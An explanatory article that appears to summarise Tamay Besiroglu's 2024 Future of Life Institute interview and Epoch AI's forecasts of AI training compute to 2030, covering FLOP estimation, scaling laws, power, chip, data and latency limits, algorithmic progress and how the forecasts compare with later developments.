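# Tamay Besiroglu on the Future of Life Institute podcast: forecasting AI in 2030 from trends

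## What is the interview, and how does Epoch AI forecast from trends?

*Tamay Besiroglu on AI in 2030* is a podcast episode about how far growth in computing power could advance artificial intelligence by the end of the decade. The Future of Life Institute released it on 11 October 2024 as part of its interview series on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies. Gus Docker, the podcast's host and director, interviews Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of the research organisation Epoch AI, for about ninety minutes.

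The conversation has ten chapters. It opens with the importance of scaling, which means training AI models with ever more computing power and data, and then turns to how capable AI systems will be in 2030. The next chapters cover agents, reasoning and planning; automating coding and mathematics; the uncertainty of investing in AI; and the gap between investment and returns. Docker and Besiroglu then discuss the roles of compute, software and data. They spend almost seventeen minutes on the computing power that models use while answering, and then discuss the returns to software research. The last chapter, on the limits to expanding compute, starts at 1:19:22.

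The institute's website has no transcript alongside this outline, so the views attributed to Besiroglu below come from the report that the two discuss, his papers, and interviews with published transcripts. Jaime Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues published the report, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, on 20 August 2024. It concludes that training runs about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's will likely be feasible by 2030.

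Besiroglu was one of Epoch's seven founders. Besiroglu had previously been a researcher at MIT's Future Tech Lab, led strategy for the forecasting platform Metaculus and worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*. At Epoch, Besiroglu studied the economics of computing and broad trends in machine learning, before leaving in 2025 to start the company Mechanize. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla, its director, describes Epoch as a nonprofit that gathers data on AI, builds benchmarks and publishes research, and that takes no position on AI policy or on whether advancing AI is good for society.

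Epoch is funded by grants and paid work. The largest grant listed in Epoch AI's *Support us* is $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Some of Epoch's clients are companies whose future it forecasts, including OpenAI, which commissioned a mathematics benchmark, and Google DeepMind, which commissioned a 2025 successor to the scaling report. But Epoch releases its data and the code for its 2030 model, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

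### Counting the compute behind a model

Epoch's forecasts start from compute, the amount of arithmetic that a computer performs. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two real numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when people run it, including any used for longer reasoning before an answer. 4e25 is shorthand for a 4 followed by 25 zeros.

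Sevilla explained why Epoch tracks compute in another podcast from October 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. He told Filan that a model's scale is one of the best predictors of its performance, and that training compute is the best measure of scale Epoch has found.

Epoch AI's forecasts draw on a database that Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos began before Epoch existed, when they recorded the model sizes and training resources in about a hundred important papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it covered more than 3,700 models going back to 1950 by 24 November 2026. Analysts rarely use all of them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out, and a large-scale model as one trained with at least 1e23 FLOP.

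Developers often leave out the FLOP count, and then Epoch has to work it out. Its preferred method, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, is to count operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contains parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six:

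training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer trains a model on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

When the architecture or the data are secret, Epoch goes by the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. Chips spend time waiting for memory and for the network, and in large training runs utilisation is typically 30–50%. Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained for 72 days (6.2 million seconds) on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision Meta used. With utilisation of 40%, the sum is:

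16,000 chips × 6.2e6 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4e25 FLOP

Epoch's more exact figure is 3.8e25.

Epoch has less evidence for closed models. Google published few details of how it trained Gemini Ultra, so Epoch guessed the number of chips and how long they ran. It then made a second estimate from how much compute other models had needed to reach similar benchmark scores. Both estimates came to roughly 5e25 FLOP, which Sevilla told Filan could still be off by a factor of five. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reporting. Estimates based on benchmark scores already assume a relationship between compute and benchmark performance, so Epoch warns users to exclude them from any study of that relationship.

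Epoch attaches a 90% confidence band to each entry: a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Fast growth makes these errors matter less. If compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold error equals nine or ten months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals two and a half years. Random errors largely cancel over many models, and a constant bias would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows over time would be more worrying, and could arise as the leading laboratories disclose less.

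### Fitting the line

Steady percentage growth makes a curve that shoots off the top of any ordinary chart. Epoch therefore takes the logarithm of compute, which turns steady growth into a straight line, and uses regression to find the line closest to the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

The slope *b* is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. A slope of 0.6 means fourfold growth a year, or a doubling every six months.

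Besiroglu co-wrote *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which measures growth in training compute using a dataset of 123 milestone systems. The team found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They analyzed a group of very large models separately, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, and found that compute in this group doubled about every ten months. This last figure is weak because it rests on 16 models, its interval runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months, and the team chose the models by intuition and found a statistical criterion for them afterwards.

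Earlier attempts had produced very different slopes. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one line through two separate trends. The choice of which models to include can affect a forecast more than anything else in the calculation. Over six years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about two million, doubling every six months by about 4,000, and doubling every ten months by about 150.

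Epoch AI has since moved towards selection rules that require less judgement. When it compared Chinese language models with others, it included only the rolling top ten by training compute in each group. As of September 2026, it estimated that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

The chart uses each model's release date because outsiders rarely know when training began. Sevilla told Filan that companies' unreleased models might be two or even four times larger than the public ones.

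Nobody has a firm explanation of why the line is so straight. Better hardware accounts for only part of the growth. By Sevilla's figures, chips used for training improved by around 35% a year at fixed precision. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic add something, but the largest factor is increased spending by companies. Sevilla guesses that they raise spending gradually because a giant run can fail, and because a company that waits a year gets better methods and somewhat better chips for its money. If that is right, the line mostly reflects budgets, and growth can slow when companies stop raising spending as quickly, well before it reaches any physical limit.

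### From compute to model size, data and performance

A trend in compute forecasts nothing about performance until something connects the two. The connection is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

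L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third is the penalty for limited training. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns.

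With a fixed budget there is a trade-off. Since compute is about 6ND, doubling the parameters halves the tokens the developer can afford. Compute-optimal training means splitting the budget so that loss is lowest, and minimising the formula under that constraint gives:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

where C is training compute. The fitted values of α and β are close to each other, so both exponents are close to one half. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows in its derivation, this is why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test the idea. They gave it the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and 1.4 trillion tokens in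 place of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

The rule replaced one from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a tenfold increase in compute budget should go mostly into model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the error to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adapted to the length of each run. The relationship was real, but it had been measured badly, and for two years the field built models that were too big for their data.

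Combining the two formulas gives training compute of about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². A hundredfold increase in compute therefore goes toward a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data.

Developers often depart from the rule on purpose. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for every token, so a smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, and training it for much longer than the rule suggests can be worthwhile. Llama 3 8B is an extreme case, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Even the 405B model was trained on around 39 tokens per parameter, a figure that comes from dividing its 3.8e25 training FLOP by six times its parameters to get the number of tokens. These higher ratios matter for forecasts that start from the supply of text, because with a fixed stock of tokens, training at 40 per parameter instead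 of 20 halves the compute of the largest possible run.

Algorithmic progress also lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, and Sevilla estimated the reduction for language models at about 3x a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms since some base year. With physical compute growing 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows about 12x a year. As an example, Sevilla said the researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700, when by Karpathy's estimate the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019. Some of that drop in cost comes from cheaper chips, though, so the example overstates the gain from algorithms.

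### Extending the line, and what "feasible" means

Epoch AI starts with the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B and assumes that training compute grows 4.1x a year for six years, which gives 3.8e25 × 4.1⁶ ≈ 2e29 FLOP at the end of the decade. The harder step is working out what might slow this growth before then. Epoch considers electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the latency wall, a limit set by training steps that must happen one after another.

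For power and chips, Epoch projects the supply in 2030, estimates what share a single developer could get, and converts that share into FLOP. For chips, it uses the same calculation as for Llama, going from the number of chips to FLOP. At 2e15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, 16 million chips would perform 2e29 FLOP in six months. For data, Epoch uses the Chinchilla rule.

Few of the inputs are known exactly, so Epoch gives each a range, draws random values many times, and reports the spread of results as an 80% interval. It also links some inputs, so that simulations in which chips are scarce tend to have longer training runs. Some ranges come from industry data and others from what the team calls "our own guesses and intuitions". The intervals therefore reflect how unsure the researchers were, assuming there are no limits beyond these four.

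The result is an estimate of what a determined developer could do. Epoch left the question of whether any developer will do it outside the report's scope, but noted that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the largest run in 2030 is twenty times smaller than 2e29 FLOP because investors lost patience, the feasibility estimate could still be right. It would be wrong if a company had the money but couldn't get the electricity.

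In practice, feasible growth is hard to separate from actual growth, because supply depends on expected demand. Epoch bases its power estimates partly on what utilities and analysts expect data centres to use, and concedes that forecasts of actual growth are arguably a conservative guide to feasible growth. A rush of investment could make more growth feasible. In September 2025, Epoch went beyond feasibility and argued in *What will AI look like in 2030?* that scaling is likely to continue through 2030. This is a prediction about what companies will do, so a collapse in spending would refute it.

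## Can training runs keep growing fourfold a year until 2030?

The largest known training runs in August 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP. If that grew fourfold a year, it would reach Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI compares the jump from GPT-4 to a run of that size with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Whether a developer could train a model that large depends on power, chips, data and latency.

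### Electric power

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of networking, supporting processors and cooling. The 16,000 chips behind Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed about 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI did not expect it to need 5,000 times the power. Chips had been getting 1.28 times more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to a factor of 4 by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would save another factor of 2. Runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, and a run that lasts three times as long needs a third of the power at any moment. The savings multiply to 4 × 2 × 3 = 24:

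27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 gigawatts (GW)

US data centres drew about 20 GW in total at the time. The factor of 3 for longer runs is the least certain part of the calculation. It would extend Llama's 72-day training run to seven months, and a developer that trains for that long may lose to a rival that starts later with better methods.

Epoch thought a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A developer can exceed that limit by splitting the run across several sites. Each site works on its own part of the data, and the sites exchange their corrections to the model only once per batch, so fibre links between distant data centres are probably fast enough.

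To estimate the power available to such a network, the team started from about 40 GW of US data centre capacity and projected growth of 15% a year, to 90 GW in 2030. Other computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, giving the run 8 GW. The 30 GW is the difference between two large projections, so it changes a lot with the growth rate. Growth of 10% a year would leave about 12 GW for AI, and 20% would leave about 60 GW. Epoch's range for a single run is correspondingly wide, at 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

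Developers could also pay for new power stations. Epoch estimated that even then, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Time is a harder problem than cost. In the US, new transmission lines take about ten years, new plants had been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Because of these delays, the team kept to existing forecasts of growth.

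### Chips

Epoch counts different kinds of AI chip in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia was on course to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Memory and packaging limited the production of AI chips more than the making of processors did. Two million H100s would take up only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid delays, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Memory makers had nearly sold out of high-bandwidth memory until 2026, and TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year. From figures like these, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips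 would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

The team added up chip production to 2030 and assumed that the best-supplied developer could put about a quarter of the world's stock into one run, based on Google's share in early 2024. The median estimate for a single run is 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range is 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

### Training data

The largest known training datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion without duplicates, or about 30 times as many. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 30 times the text also trains a model 30 times larger, so compute rises 30 × 30 = 900 times, to about 8e28 FLOP. That is less than half of 2e29 FLOP, which would take about 800 trillion tokens.

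Images and video could make up the difference. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch's central guess is that each image or second is equivalent to 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. But plausible values run from 2 to 290 tokens per image, and Epoch calls its conversion "an extremely rough guess". Nobody knows how much of the material is good enough to use, or how many times a developer can usefully repeat it. The final estimate is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Since compute grows with the square of the data, this fifty-fold range in data becomes a range of several thousandfold in compute, from 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, the widest of the four.

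These figures leave out synthetic data, which AI models generate for training. The team estimated that generating enough good text for a new model might take about as much compute as training it, so synthetic data could lift the limit but might roughly double the compute needed. It works best in areas like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and throw out the bad ones. In 2024 it was unclear how far this would extend to other subjects, or whether heavy reliance on synthetic data would make models worse.

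### The latency wall

A developer feeds tokens to a model in batches. The chips process each batch in parallel, then must combine their results and update the parameters before they can start the next one. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve each update and most of the added compute is wasted.

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph worked out the resulting limit in a 2024 paper, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* summarises. A model with N parameters, trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens, needs 20N/B updates. If the run lasts for time t, each update can take at most tB/(20N). During an update, the data passes forward through every layer of the model and back again, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. After every multiplication the chips wait for each other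 for at least some delay τ. With L layers, an update takes at least 4Lτ, and therefore:

N ≤ tB / (80Lτ)

For a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and would take 2e31 FLOP to train. In the August report, Epoch allowed for larger batches and for slower communication across a big cluster, and estimated 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. These figures are all far above what fourfold annual growth would reach by 2030.

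Training would become inefficient much earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month run beyond about 2e28 FLOP, current chips would spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. That is only a tenth of the compute forecast for the 2030 run. A developer could continue past this point but would need more chips for the same result. Larger batches may solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the critical batch size grows faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed, which would move the threshold to about 3e30 FLOP. Too little research has been published to settle the question, though the leading laboratories may have their own.

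### Combining the four limits

Epoch AI gives these ranges for 2030:

| Limit | Supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | – | 3e30–1e32 |

Epoch produced the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random but making some of them move together. Companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power too, so the team gave the growth rates of the two a correlation of 0.5. Run length has a correlation of −0.7 with improvement in chips, because developers lose less by training for longer when new chips are only slightly better. These correlations affect the answer because the tightest limit determines how large a run can be, and if power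 and chips varied independently, one or the other would fall short more often.

Power would limit training runs first, followed by chips. The team thought power would be easier to expand, since many companies can build power stations but very few can make advanced memory or package chips. The low estimates for power, chips and data are all below 2e29 FLOP, so there is a real chance of falling short of that scale even if it is "likely feasible". But a limit ten times lower than expected would end fourfold growth only about 20 months early.

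### The forecast against the record

Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 implies a largest run of roughly 1e27 FLOP by late 2026. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from the company now called SpaceXAI, at about 5e26 FLOP. That factor-of-two difference is within the error of such estimates. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the trend implied less than 2e26 FLOP, so it was well above the trend, and Epoch has not identified a larger run since.

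Some leading models have used much less. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks competition left OpenAI enough time to scale up post-training, the further training of a base model, only on a smaller model. Anthropic may be further below the line. On 4 December, it released its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic stated with this release that its frontier models mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, including post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, Anthropic seems to have built some of its best models with a tenth of the compute on Epoch's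 line.

OpenAI may have returned to larger runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, attributes the faster fall to two years of accumulated research and to OpenAI scaling up pretraining after failing to do so over the same period. That is an outsider's guess, and OpenAI's loss figures alone can't separate the effects of more compute from those of better methods.

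A shortage of hardware does not explain why known training runs are no larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform about 9e27 FLOP in three months, several times what the trend line requires. It could repeat Grok 4's training in five days. However, several companies share the site, and its owner may never run it as a single training cluster.

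Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, based on only ten observations. In June 2026 it expected no data centre much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need a little over four times that many.

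The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth also varies by supplier. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

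The 2.5x figure fits the 2024 forecast. Epoch had assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, for combined growth of 1.9x to 2.9x. If training runs grow fourfold a year while the world's AI compute grows 2.5x, the largest run's share of that compute grows 1.6x a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the September 2025 report for Google DeepMind, put that share at about 2.5% while a run is under way. At 1.6x a year, it would reach 26% in 2030, which is as much as Epoch thought one developer could devote to one run. If training runs instead grew 5x a year, the rate Epoch measures for language models, the share would reach that level in early 2029. Longer runs or lower-precision arithmetic would delay this somewhat.

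Developers can still increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, across research, training and inference. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Continued fourfold growth depends mainly on rising budgets. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x. Together these give compute growth of 5.2x a year, roughly the measured trend. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 3.5x a year, from spending growth of 2.6x and a 1.35x improvement in compute per dollar. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at 1.49x a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years, compared with 20 months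 at the fourfold rate. Costs that rise 3.5x a year multiply 150-fold in four years, so revenue would have to grow very quickly to keep up.

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, but this source of growth may also be running out. Epoch AI warns that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but this would increase the demand for power.

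AI computing already drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5x a year and energy efficiency keeps improving 1.28x a year, electricity demand will nearly double each year, reaching hundreds of gigawatts by 2030. Much of this demand would fall on the US. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 72%. In 2024, Epoch thought adding more than about 100 GW for AI would take an unprecedented effort.

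Epoch's *AI in 2030* still forecasts that the largest run will reach 1e29 FLOP by 2030, about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. Companies' spending plans already cover the clusters needed until 2028. After that, the forecast depends on AI revenue continuing to rise and on Epoch's judgement that no technical obstacle is clearly strong enough to stop the trend. For instance, Epoch accepts that developers may run out of public text before 2027 but expects synthetic data to fill the gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems, from which the model generated trillions more.

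Power looks like a tighter constraint in the 2025 forecast than in the 2024 one. Epoch now expects the largest run to need about 10 GW, up from 6 GW, even though it would use half as much compute. That is over three times as much power per FLOP, which roughly cancels the saving from longer runs in the earlier calculation. Epoch now thinks run length could level off, with recent frontier runs lasting about two months. It also acknowledges that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be too hard to organise by 2030. At 10 GW for 1e29 FLOP, a developer limited to 3 GW could train a model with about 3e28 FLOP, which fourfold annual growth would reach in the spring of 2029.

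## What do these trends say about what AI will be able to do?

A model trained with 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. GPT-2 could write a few plausible paragraphs, while GPT-4 could write working code and did well in many exams meant for people. In a January 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* with Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, Sevilla said that Epoch expects the same jump again by default.

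The analogy assumes that multiplying compute by the same factor brings a similar gain in ability at any scale, including scales nobody has tried. It also assumes that everything else that improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4 will improve again. Algorithms may improve by more this time, because GPT-4 came four years after GPT-2 and 2030 is seven years after GPT-4. At Sevilla's rate of 3x a year, algorithms improved by a factor of about 80 in the first period and would improve by a factor of about 2,200 in the second. But part of the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came from training a text predictor to follow instructions, a change that developers can make only once.

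To say how big such a jump is, one needs a scale for ability. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

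The team then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the increase in compute. A 10,000-fold increase would therefore raise capability by 0.168 × ln(10,000) ≈ 1.5 units, or one and a half times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Using each family's slope separately gives between 1.1 and 1.8 units. The largest of these models was trained with about 4e25 FLOP, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, and it leaves out improvements in algorithms.

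### How fast algorithms improve

Besiroglu helped to produce the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gathered the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Then they took Hoffmann's scaling law and let each model's parameters and data count for more the later it appeared:

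N_eff = N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a base year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement. Since compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The team tried about 90 versions of the model and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit.

Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of 2.7x a year, which is close to Sevilla's figure. The uncertainty compounds over time. Over six years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 33x, while one of 4.5 months gives about 65,000x.

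Ho and colleagues also extrapolated backwards and found that better algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, compared with roughly a million from physical compute. They urged caution about the first figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. Developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

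In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000x gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10x, and they estimated from other research that the remaining ones added less than another 10x. The rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. When the team compared transformers with the older LSTM design, the transformer's advantage was 7.9x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360x. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

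Their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation too. But if they are right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from the growth of compute, which made a few good ideas more and more valuable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. The forecast for 2030 multiplies 4x from compute by 3x from algorithms, which treats the two as independent. If they aren't, the slowdown in compute growth that might come after 2028 would slow algorithmic progress as well.

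Better data may matter more than better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved the models as much as 12x more compute would have, and newer methods as much as 3.7x more. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9x a year, at the low end of the 2024 interval. These models used at most 1e19 FLOP, and the leading laboratories have unpublished data and methods.

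The benchmark scale gives a higher figure because it also captures improvements made after pretraining. At fixed compute, capability rose about 0.30 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6x a year. Ho and colleagues put the range at 1x to 50x. Over seven years, 0.30 units a year adds about 2 units to the 1.5 from compute. That would put the 2030 model more than three GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps ahead of GPT-4.

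### Spending compute on the answer

A developer can also improve results by using more compute to run the model after training, known as inference compute. The model can write out its reasoning step by step, or attempt a problem many times and choose among the answers. Besiroglu said in *Epoch After Hours* that Epoch had earlier estimated that 100 times more inference compute improves results about as much as 10 times more training compute. He said that o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, supported this estimate.

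Whether extra training or extra inference takes less compute overall depends on how many questions need the extra inference. Suppose a model uses as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training, which Epoch AI considers roughly right, and call each amount 1. Training with 10 times the compute produces a model about 3.2 times larger under the Chinchilla rule, so inference also takes about 3.2 times as much compute and the total is about 13. Using 100 times the inference compute on every question brings the total to 101, while using it on one question in a hundred brings the total to about 3.

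The philosopher Toby Ord describes an extreme case in *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview recorded in May 2025. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved about 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with about 20% for o1, but it used about a thousand times more compute. For each puzzle, o3 made 1,024 attempts, each as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer. Ord's 10-year-old could solve one of these puzzles in a couple of minutes. OpenAI's chart was consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1.

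Ord still thinks such results are informative because they preview what will be affordable a year or more later. By Besiroglu's estimate, increasing inference compute a thousandfold has about the same effect as increasing training compute 30-fold, which would take two and a half years at fourfold growth a year. However, Erdil said in the same podcast episode that researchers did not understand this trade-off well, so the estimate is uncertain.

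### Forecasts for 2030 and how they look now

Asked in *Epoch After Hours* whether AI would automate all work by 2030, Besiroglu answered that this was "probably too soon". Besiroglu thought another 10,000-fold increase in compute would go a long way towards a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that uses a computer to do a remote employee's job, such as IT support or accounting. Besiroglu expected AI to solve benchmarks earlier. Even Epoch's hardest mathematics problems take people hours, while important work often takes weeks or months, and models would need somewhat longer to learn to carry out plans of that length.

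Erdil thought the main obstacle was how much data models need to learn something new. A junior employee learns how a company works in a few months from a small number of examples. A model that has failed at a mathematics problem often describes a new approach and then repeats the old one. Erdil did not expect anyone to fix this directly, but thought that enough compute would eventually overcome the problem, as it had in chess and Go.

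In September 2025, Epoch AI made more specific forecasts in *AI in 2030*. Its rule was that once models begin to make real progress on a task as compute grows, they will usually keep improving. Epoch extended the trends on existing benchmarks and predicted that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from plain-language descriptions, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology lab protocols. Epoch called this a minimum. It declined to predict when AI would match skilled people at every cognitive task, partly because some tasks, such as proving a substantive new theorem without help, showed little improvement with scale.

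That example soon looked dated because, as gw mentions, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, by November 2026. The S-shaped curve may explain why benchmark trends gave so little warning. When a task is far too hard for current models, they all score close to zero, and scores barely move as the underlying capability improves, then rise quickly. The lack of visible progress in 2025 was therefore weak evidence about what AI would be able to do in 2030, or even in 2026.

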